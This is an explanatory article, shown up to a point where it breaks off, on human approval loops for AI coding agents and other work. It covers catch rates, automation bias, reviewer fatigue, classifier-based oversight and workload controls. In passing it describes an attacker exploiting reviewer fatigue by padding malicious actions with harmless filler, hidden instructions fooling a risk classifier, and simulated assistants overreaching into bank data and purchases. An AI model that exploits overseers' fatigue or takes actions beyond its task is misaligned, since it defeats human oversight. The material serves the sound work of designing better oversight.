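# Why human reviewers approve what they should reject, and how to detect it

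## What an approval loop is and what counts as a bad approval

An approval loop is a process in which a proposed action waits until a person approves or rejects it. Offices used such loops long before artificial intelligence (AI). A payment clerk checks an invoice that a colleague has entered, then releases or withholds the money. A health insurer's doctor signs, or declines to sign, a decision to refuse payment for a treatment. Developers of AI systems now use approval loops too, often under the name "human in the loop". The person who approves or rejects is the reviewer, and the person or AI system whose action awaits approval is the requester. Having a reviewer does not by itself make the loop safe. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current AI agents weaken the capacities a reviewer needs.

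The main example here is a coding agent that asks before it runs a command. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model inside software that repeatedly plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools and observes the outcome. The software turns the model's output into actions, and developers can add an approval checkpoint at that point. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, has such a checkpoint. If the agent has changed some code and needs to run the tests next, the program, in the manual mode that Anthropic documents, stops and displays a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. The developer can approve the command, approve it and turn off further questions about commands of that form, approve it and switch to automatic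 checking, or reject it.

Manual mode is no longer the default for most paying individuals and teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August an automated classifier would check the actions in new sessions instead. The company still recommends that people review actions that affect important production systems.

### The parts of the loop

An approval loop has five parts: the request, the information on the reviewer's screen, the reviewer, the decision and the log.

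The request is the exact action that an approval allows, such as running a command as written, paying a stated sum into a stated bank account, or sending the insurer's letter to the patient. Approval always refers to that action, even when the action is a refusal. When the insurer's doctor approves a refusal, the patient's claim fails, so a doctor who signs everything is reviewing the insurer's drafts leniently even though the result is harsh for patients.

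Approval prompts often give reviewers little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask only "Allow this action?" with no context, and most prompts in commercial use show a single raw command line. That line may not reveal what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of python3 setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in setup.py to run. Designers could show more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared four screens in a user study in which 80 volunteers made 960 approve-or-deny decisions: a conventional prompt, one with the details of the action, one that added the policy in force and a chronological history, and one that organized those same facts around the cumulative consequence of approving.

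The clerk and the doctor review work that other people have prepared, but a developer who uses a coding agent reviews an action that serves the developer's own task. The developer is therefore both user and overseer, as Mitchell and colleagues observe.

The reviewer approves or rejects the request, sometimes with a reason. In Claude Code, a developer can add a comment to a rejection, and the agent receives it as the reason for the denial and continues from there. The answer "yes, and don't ask again" also approves future requests. For a typed command, it usually saves a rule that also covers later sessions in the same code repository. Requests that match the rule then go ahead without a prompt and are left out of any count of what the reviewer approved.

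The log records who made the request, exactly what it was, what the screen displayed, who decided, and how. It needs time stamps for both when the reviewer opened the request and when they decided it, because review time is the time between the two.

### When an approval is bad

A bad approval is one that the same reviewer, or a qualified peer, would refuse given enough time, information and independence. The definition doesn't depend on whether the approval causes harm. If a clerk approves an invoice without questioning an unexplained new bank account, the approval is bad even if the account turns out to be genuine. Releasing a prepayment that was justified by everything anyone could have known is not a bad approval, even if the supplier goes bankrupt the next day.

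To check an approval against this definition, an auditor can give the case again to the same reviewer, without time pressure, or to a qualified peer who has not seen the first decision, and compare the answers. Hiding the first decision helps prevent anchoring. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, and a colleague's decision could plausibly have the same effect. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) used a similar procedure to judge AI agents that operate phones. Two experts each labelled a sample of 200 outputs without seeing the model's name, the reference label, the automated score or the other expert's answer, and a third expert then adjudicated.

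It is useful to compare reviewers' decisions with those they would make if unhurried, because people who can review carefully often do not. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Of 201 respondents, 147 knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, but the survey found no association between that awareness and more careful approval. These are self-reports, and an approval without close review is a bad approval only if a closer look would have led the reviewer to refuse.

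The standard fails where competent people disagree. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators labelled 156 scenarios according to whether an AI agent should simply act or do one of three more cautious things. Pairs of annotators agreed 74% to 80% of the time on whether the agent should act. But each annotator chose "act" in somewhat under half of the scenarios, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.543 for whether to act and 0.437 for all four labels. When one of these annotators would call an approval bad, another would often call it correct.

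Some of this disagreement comes from missing facts. In an example from scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a command that displays a settings file is dangerous only if the developer keeps access keys there. Better information on the screen would settle such cases. Other disagreements depend on how much risk an organisation will accept, and for those a rule written beforehand has to replace the judgment of peers. Where peers still disagree, counting the case separately is more honest than calling it a good or bad approval.

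### Four outcomes and three rates

With a standard in place, every review has one of four outcomes.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Action should go ahead | Correct approval | Wrongful rejection |
| Action should be rejected | Bad approval | Catch |

A wrongful rejection is a refusal of an action that should have gone ahead. Three rates follow from the table:

- catch rate = catches ÷ (catches + bad approvals)
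- wrongful rejection rate = wrongful rejections ÷ (wrongful rejections + correct approvals)
- approval rate = (correct approvals + bad approvals) ÷ all requests

The approval rate is the easiest of these to obtain because it doesn't require knowing which requests were bad, but that also makes it a poor measure of a reviewer's quality. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests should be rejected. Reviewer A catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly rejects 20 of the other 990. Reviewer B reads nothing and rejects 28 requests at random. Both approve 972 requests, an approval rate of 97.2%. But B had a 2.8% chance of rejecting any given request, so B catches 10 × 0.028 = 0.28 bad requests on average, and none at all in about three such batches out of four. A reviewer who approved everything would also catch none.

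| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B, on average | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches | 8 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Bad approvals | 2 | 9.72 | 10 |
| Wrongful rejections | 20 | 27.72 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 97.2% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 2.0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Share of decisions that are correct | 97.8% | 96.3% | 99.0% |

The bottom row is misleading because bad requests are so rare that the reviewer who approves everything is right more often than A. Whether A's reviewing is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a wrongful rejection does one unit of harm and a bad approval does *k* units, A's errors do 2*k* + 20 units and approving everything does 10*k*, so A does better once *k* exceeds 2.5. A deleted database is easily more than 2.5 times as harmful as a short delay. But 20 of A's 28 refusals were mistaken, so a manager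 who hears only the requesters' complaints could conclude that A is the problem.

Real approval rates are similar to the invented one. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and interprets this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. The rate alone isn't enough to show that, because most of the prompts probably concern safe commands, and a reviewer as careful as A would have the same approval rate. Stronger evidence comes from the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the catch rate was 13.6%.

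Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which requests were bad, which an ordinary log does not record. One way to find out is to use planted cases, which are harmless test requests with known right answers, mixed into the reviewer's normal work. Another is outcome tracking, in which someone follows approved actions to see which caused harm or needed reversal, and links the results to the reviews. Outcome tracking can uncover bad approvals, but it reveals little about wrongful rejections because a refused action leaves no outcome to follow.

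### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or its silence, in place of one's own check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. It produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when a developer approves a destructive command because no safety warning appeared. It also produces errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when a developer accepts the description "Run the test suite" without reading the different command beneath it.

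In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured two errors among 80 students using a simplified flight simulator: missing events that an aid didn't announce and following its bad advice. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments never were. The aid gave no prompt on 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed this bad advice an average of 3.92 times, and only one never followed it.

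The aid still helped. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Students with the aid put its reliability at about 81%, but it was actually 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain their errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* similarly found that correct computer support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support, meaning missing or false alerts, increased them by 86.6%.

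A bad approval of an AI system's request does not prove automation bias, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure, proposed by Goddard and colleagues in 2012, which counts the cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. These cases can't be counted from an ordinary approval prompt, because the reviewer sees the proposal before forming a view. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act nevertheless requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act names no other psychological bias, though overseers are likely to have several.

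### Causes and controls

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had given up reviewing permission information because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload. Workload leads to bad approvals by leaving less attention for each request and by causing approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as approval requests repeat. Time pressure makes reviewers decide before they have finished the check that would have exposed the problem, although *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that findings conflict on whether it strengthens automation bias in particular. Authority pressure is pressure to approve because of the rank, expertise or claimed identity of whoever wants the approval. It leads reviewers to approve despite their doubts because refusing looks risky for them personally. Lack of expertise leaves reviewers unable to recognise a bad request and inclined to defer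 to people or systems that seem to know more. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes this deference among people who oversee automated systems.

Controls against bad approvals are either preventive, which stop an error before it happens, or detective, which reveal it afterwards. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) tells federal managers to prioritize prevention. The advice suits approval loops, because finding a bad approval later will not bring back deleted data or money that has left the account.

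The loop is a preventive control on the requester, but the reviewer needs controls too. Qualification routing prevents errors by sending each request to a reviewer with proven competence in that kind of case. A command that alters a customer database goes to someone who has shown they can judge such commands, and an insurer's decision on a heart operation goes to a cardiologist. A record of who reviewed what helps detect errors. If the cardiologist was on leave and a dermatologist signed that week's decisions, the written routing rule would be unchanged, and an auditor could find the cases that need a second look only by checking the log.

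## Deciding how much to send to a reviewer

A cardiologist who judges heart operations well will still approve some that should be rejected if too many requests arrive in a day. Whoever runs an approval process therefore has to decide how many requests each reviewer sees and what happens to the rest.

### How workload leads to bad approvals

The most obvious effect of a heavy load is less time for each case. Suppose that 120 requests arrive in a day, a proper check takes 4 minutes, and the reviewer has 300 minutes left after meetings and other duties. Checking every request would allow only 300 ÷ 120 = 2.5 minutes for each. At 4 minutes each, the reviewer could check only 300 ÷ 4 = 75 requests, and the other 45 would have to wait, go to someone else or go ahead unreviewed.

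The number of decisions won't show the shortage of time, because a reviewer can make 120 decisions either by cutting every check to 2.5 minutes or by checking 75 requests properly and clicking through the last 45. The planned average should be below 75 requests a day, because an average of 75 would give the reviewer too many on every busier day.

Habituation can produce bad approvals even when reviewers have plenty of time. A developer who has approved forty harmless test runs learns that the answer is always yes, and starts answering before reading. Nothing corrects the habit, because the test runs were safe whether or not the developer read the prompts. If the forty-first command deletes files, its prompt has the same layout and buttons as the others.

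Reviewers may also become less attentive the longer they watch. Psychologists call the resulting fall in detection of rare events the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Mackworth asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after about 30 minutes. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, list rules meant to counter the effect, such as breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage security. The rarity of bad requests is a separate cause of misses, and it affects reviewers even at the start of a session.

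These causes need different remedies. Extra time doesn't help a developer who has stopped reading the prompts, and a rest break doesn't remove the harmless prompts that led them to stop.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence about coding agents comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, with professional testers it hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

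The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers rejected only 6 that it allowed. Both caught 137 commands, and neither caught the remaining 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

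If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, which is 6 more than the classifier alone.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but so might differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command.

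The early figure matters more for planning a reviewer's workload, because even testers who met the dangerous command early missed it about 83% of the time. If every tester had done as well as they did, testers would have caught about 0.17 × 1,053 = 179 commands instead of 143, and would still have missed about 874. Shorter sessions alone would therefore have prevented few of the bad approvals. Most must have had other causes, such as an existing habit of clicking, too little knowledge to recognise the danger, or indifference to a project that wasn't the testers' own.

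That indifference is one reason developers at work might do better. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, though knowing that they were being evaluated probably made them more careful. Anthropic, which designed and reported the comparison, also sells the alternative, so it has a commercial interest in showing that customers can safely let the agent run without prompts. A block rate is hard to interpret without the rate of wrongful rejections, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

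In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. So users do refuse when they engage with what is on the screen. They see plans less often than permission prompts, and plans concern their own goals. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

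Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Developers chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

Too many prompts can also lead people to turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

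### A model of a reviewer who tires

If each extra request tires the reviewer a little, sending more could eventually let more bad ones through. Turan tested this idea in a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026). He labelled 125 coding-agent actions: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The last two groups counted as dangerous. A software guard, made of fixed rules and a language model, gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold went ahead, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. The escalation rate is the share of actions sent to the reviewer.

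Turan assumed that the reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far, *l*:

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their reliability starts to fall. The slope is how much reliability falls with each further review, and r_min is the lowest level reliability can reach. Turan set the slope at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With *C* = 25, reliability is 1 for the first 25 reviews. At 50 reviews it is 1 − 0.02 × (50 − 25) = 0.5. It reaches its minimum of 0.2 at 65 reviews and stays there.

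In this model, lowering the threshold makes the guard let fewer dangerous actions through by itself, but the reviewer gets more requests and misses a larger share of the dangerous ones. Turan looked for the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through overall.

| Capacity *C* | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that got through at that rate | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
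|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of 25, sending everything let through about 12 more of the 83 dangerous actions, an increase of 15 percentage points. The guard was weak on this set, which was deliberately difficult. If the reviewer never tired, the best policy under Turan's costs would have been to send almost everything, so fatigue was the only reason to send less.

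Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it. He chose the formula and its numbers, and says that the result follows from them. His model also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's fresh testers caught about one dangerous command in six. The rates of 64% to 72% are therefore not a suitable target for a real team, particularly since an ordinary working day contains far more harmless commands than Turan's set. The simulation does give a team reason to measure whether its own catch rate falls as reviewers see more requests.

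An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding a malicious action behind harmless filler, which Turan simulated. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded about 40% of the time after 50 filler actions. When the guard sent only 26%, the reviewer did not tire until the attacker had used about 100 filler actions. After about 250, the attack succeeded roughly 80% of the time under either policy, so sending fewer actions to the reviewer only meant that the attacker needed more filler.

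Somebody also has to decide which actions are risky, and that decision greatly affects how many requests the reviewer receives. Turan had a language model label the set while playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The personas agreed moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, which is read in the same way as Krippendorff's alpha). The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe, so the reviewer would have received 38 requests under the pragmatic persona's rules and 80 under the cautious one's. AI personas with different instructions can't show how far real reviewers would agree, though the human annotators of *DelegationBench* also agreed only moderately.

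### Evidence that a lighter load may not help

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three permission designs on 113 people with no professional software background. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions. The assigned task required 11 of them. The other 7 were overreach, actions that went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The first group had to decide on each action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

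| Design | Participants | Average prompts | Overreach approved when prompted | All overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model passes on some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User writes rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those who were asked about every action, but they blocked less overreach. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

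The 66.8% overstates how much less careful these people were. People who had chosen "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so the figure leaves out many of the firmest refusals. Yan also recruited extra people for this group alone, outside the original random assignment, although the result was similar without them. Overreach is also not always a bad approval by the standard used here. The assistant asked 31 people in this group about calling the airport to confirm a flight. All of them said yes, and many would probably say yes again after thinking it over.

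The group with the model is a cleaner test of whether people pay closer attention when harmless prompts are removed. Its members saw all 7 overreach actions and only 3 others, so most of their prompts deserved suspicion. They approved 46.1% of the overreach actions, compared with 40.3% among people who saw 18 prompts, so removing the harmless prompts did not make them visibly stricter. But 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so Yan's study is weak evidence about how carefully a developer reviews a fiftieth prompt or a clerk reviews a hundredth invoice.

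#### Mammograms

Breast cancer screening provides evidence from far longer runs. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches, and decide whether to recall her for further tests. A missed cancer corresponds to a bad approval, and an unnecessary recall to a wrongful rejection.

If two readers tire as they work through a batch in the same order, both will be at their worst for the same women, so having one work backwards should catch more cancers. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested this in the randomized CO-OPS trial, with 360 readers at 46 centres and 1,194,147 women. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order, a difference that chance could easily explain.

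The median batch was only 35 women, so the trial might have missed fatigue that sets in later. In a 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore used the trial's time stamps to follow readers through up to 200 cases without a 20-minute break. The average time per case fell from 73.7 seconds at the start to 55.1 seconds at the 200th case. Over the same span, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% with no measurable change in cancer detection, so readers raised fewer false alarms.

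A Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find a small drop in cancer detection. Over the first 100 cases, detected cancers fell by 5% in relative terms and false alarms by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss this study and suggest that readers in both countries came to demand stronger evidence before recalling anyone. In England this mostly reduced false alarms, while in Norway it may also have led readers to miss some cancers. A reviewer of payments or commands could likewise come to demand stronger evidence before rejecting a request. If the bad requests are obvious, this will mostly reduce wrongful rejections, but if they are borderline, the reviewer will also catch fewer of them.

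Mammogram readers differ from most reviewers in ways that probably protect their accuracy. They set their own pace, choose their own breaks, read at least 5,000 cases a year and audit their results against those of their peers. Reading the images is their job, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a developer's work. The trial's findings also apply only to screening programmes in which two readers work separately, according to *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research.

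The trial also doesn't show that working hours are harmless. *Fatigue in radiology* describes an analysis of 2.9 million radiological examinations in which Hanna and colleagues found more major discrepancies when shifts were longer and volumes were higher. Busy days may also bring harder cases, so the association doesn't prove that workload caused the errors.

#### Parole judges and decision fatigue

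Researchers also dispute whether making decisions is itself exhausting. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, define decision fatigue as the tendency to put less effort into decisions as the mental burden of making them builds up over a long period. The best-known example is a study of Israeli parole boards by Danziger and colleagues. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* summarises the study as finding that prisoners had a much better chance of a favourable decision early in the day, and that the rate recovered after lunch. One popular account, Factcovery's *Decision Fatigue* (2026), puts the rate at 65% in the morning, nearly zero just before lunch and 65% again afterwards.

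The order of the cases may explain much of that pattern. According to the magazine Success, a later analysis showed that a rational judge who never tired could produce the same pattern by scheduling short, easily approved cases differently within a session. The researchers concluded that the original study had probably overestimated the effect.

Two later tests, both planned in advance, found little or no effect. The company blog Risely describes a 2016 project in which 23 laboratories, with 2,141 participants, tested the underlying idea that self-control runs down with use. The effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) examined a national telephone service where nurses judge how urgently callers need care. The study covered 231,076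 calls and 174 nurses, according to Risely, and found no evidence of decision fatigue.

Other field data do link workload to decisions. *Thinking versus Doing* (Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues, 2026) reports that emergency physicians admitted 28% more patients of the same kind when their working conditions were in the busiest tenth than when they were in the least busy tenth. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day.

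The direction of the change varies. If the parole boards did tire, tiredness made them refuse more often, while busy physicians took the cautious option and admitted the patient. Busy people seem to fall back on whatever is easiest or safest for themselves. In most approval loops that means approving, because a refusal needs a reason and brings a complaint. The null result for nurses also doesn't rule out habituation, because a nurse has to question every caller and can't approve with a reflexive click.

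### Ways to reduce the load

The evidence is strong enough to conclude that additional checks don't always add safety, but it doesn't establish how many requests per day are safe. An organisation with too many requests can sort them, batch them, cap them or let software decide some of them, but each option involves a trade-off.

#### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

Sorting means reserving human review for actions that could do serious harm or can't be undone. The expected benefit of a review is roughly the chance that the request should be rejected, times the reviewer's catch rate, times the harm avoided. Suppose one file edit in 1,000 is bad and takes 10 minutes to undo. With a catch rate of 80%, reviewing an edit saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.008 minutes, far less than the 4 minutes the review takes. Now suppose one database change in 100 is bad and destroys two days' work,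 or 960 minutes. Reviewing a change saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 960 = 7.7 minutes, so the review is worthwhile. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it would save only 1.3 minutes. Reviewers therefore need enough time and information to catch the bad requests among the important ones.

With the 120 requests from the earlier sum, sorting might work out like this:

| Kind of request | Requests | Treatment | Minutes |
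|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes and easy to undo | 70 | Goes ahead, with a log entry | 0 |
| Costly but recoverable | 35 | 4-minute check | 140 |
| High stakes or irreversible | 15 | 8-minute check | 120 |
| Total | 120 | | 260 |

The reviewer now has 40 minutes to spare and can spend twice as long on the requests that matter most. But nobody will catch a bad request among the 70, including a dangerous one that was sorted there by mistake. This makes it risky to sort by the apparent type of command, as the python3 setup.py example showed.

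Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends a similar scheme in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. Agents can read data without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. AWS advises sorting requests by fixed rules. If a language model did this instead and read the same untrusted text as the agent, hidden instructions in that text could lead it to mark a dangerous request as low-risk.

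Standing approvals such as "yes, and don't ask again" also determine which actions reach a reviewer. AWS advises limiting each one to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and keeping it revocable. People left to set their own rules tend towards extremes, so an organisation will usually do better to write the rules itself. Most of Yan's participants chose "ask" and settled little in advance, while many Claude Code users have rules that let the agent run any Python script.

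#### Batching

A reviewer can also hold non-urgent requests and decide them together, instead of interrupting other work for each one. The CO-OPS trial gives this some support. According to a summary from CLAHRC WM, an English health research collaboration, CO-OPS considered batches of up to 60 cases likely to be beneficial, because recalls fell over that range while cancer detection held steady. Batching can also expose a pattern, such as three payments to the same new bank account that each look ordinary alone.

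Reviewing requests in batches delays decisions. A supplier can usually wait until the afternoon for payment, but a coding agent may have to stop until the developer answers. A reviewer who sees a long list of near-identical harmless requests is also tempted to approve them all at once, which brings back the habituation that a lighter load was meant to prevent.

Developers can also approve a coding agent's plan before it starts work. This replaces many small interruptions with one decision that developers evidently do think about. But a plan to "clean up old files" doesn't specify which files the agent will delete, so a destructive command still needs its own check.

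#### Capping the daily load

A daily cap on requests directly protects the reviewer's time for each one. In the earlier calculation, the cap would be at most 75 requests a day. But the requests above the cap form a queue unless they have somewhere else to go. With 45 left over each day, 225 are waiting after five days, and the reviewer would need three full days to clear them. The organisation has to pay for a second reviewer, accept the delay or refuse the requests nobody has reached. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the system blocks it. Blocking a deletion is safe, but since most requests are harmless, most of the blocked ones should have been approved.

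The right cap on a reviewer's workload depends on the work. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, while mammogram readers stayed accurate through 200 cases. A team should base its first daily cap on how long a proper check takes, then lower it if its reviewers' catch rate falls before they reach the cap.

#### Letting software settle routine cases

Software doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's study it caught far more than people did. It still makes mistakes, and reducing one kind tends to increase the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of an earlier two-stage version. The first stage, a quick filter, wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a separate set of 52 from real sessions. The second stage rechecked whatever the first had flagged, which cut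 false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

For every 10,000 harmless actions, a reviewer would see about 850 false alarms if they handled everything the quick filter flagged, but about 40 if both stages ran first. Using both stages also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 examples, but Anthropic calls it "the honest number" and says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. To try to protect the classifier from hidden instructions, Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages from it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy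 a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

When software settles the easy cases, the remaining ones take longer on average. If it leaves 45 of the 120 requests and each now takes 7 minutes, the reviewer has 315 minutes of work and still only 300 minutes to do it.

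## Giving each decision enough time

A reviewer with few requests can still have too little time for one of them. Workload is the number of cases a reviewer has to check, while time pressure comes from a deadline on a particular case. A payment clerk with only three invoices to check is under time pressure if one arrives at 3:55 p.m. and the bank's cut-off is 4:00. A colleague with 200 requests waiting and no deadlines can spend as long as necessary on each, although the queue will grow. A second clerk would shorten that queue but wouldn't help with the 3:55 invoice, which needs a later cut-off or an earlier submission.

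Managers can also create time pressure through workload. If they expect 120 decisions from 300 minutes of reviewing, they have in effect set a deadline of 2.5 minutes per case.

### How a deadline changes a decision

A deadline affects reviewers only if missing it has consequences for them. If a late payment means an angry call from the supplier, the clerk has a personal reason to stop checking and decide based on what they already know.

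Suppose the 3:55 invoice names a new bank account. To check it fully, the clerk has to compare the account with the supplier's record (1 minute), find the letter that announced the change (3 minutes) and phone the supplier on a known number (5 minutes). That takes 9 minutes, and the clerk has 5. This is enough time for the first two checks but not for the call as well, and only the call would expose a forged letter.

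The clerk then has to fill the gap with whatever is on the screen, such as a colleague's entry or the label "matched to purchase order". According to research reviewed in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), people under time pressure tend to rely on past experience and rules of thumb instead of comparing the options systematically. These shortcuts often work, but the clerk's past experience is with genuine letters.

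Finally, approving takes one click, while rejecting requires a written reason. Without the phone call, which would have supplied that reason, the clerk has only a doubt and approves the payment. This is a bad approval because a clerk with nine minutes would have refused the payment.

A deadline tends to favour whichever decision takes less work, which isn't always approval. If approving required a written reason and rejecting took one click, a five-minute limit would lead reviewers to reject things they should approve.

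### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Researchers have studied deadlines outside the laboratory at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which works to review deadlines when deciding whether companies may sell new drugs. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported an association between approval just before a deadline and later safety problems with the drug. A follow-up study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), found that the FDA's decisions cluster before deadlines and again linked the time limits to safety problems after drugs reached the market.

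*Time Enough for Safety*, a published comment by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputes the 2012 study's analysis. In any study of this kind, the drugs decided on in the last weeks before a deadline aren't a random sample. A drug with worrying trial results may take reviewers until the deadline to assess, and may harm patients for the same reason. Drugs approved just before a deadline could therefore do more harm even if the deadline didn't make the decisions any worse. The drug studies give reason to suspect last-minute decisions, but they don't settle how much harm a deadline causes.

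The pile-up matters for approval loops whatever its effect on safety. If every payment request is due at the end of the month, a clerk has a heavy workload on the last day even if the monthly total is modest. Spreading out the due dates would help without extra staff.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours per application

Stronger evidence comes from the US Patent Office, where examiners approve or reject patent applications. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through their careers, using 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012.

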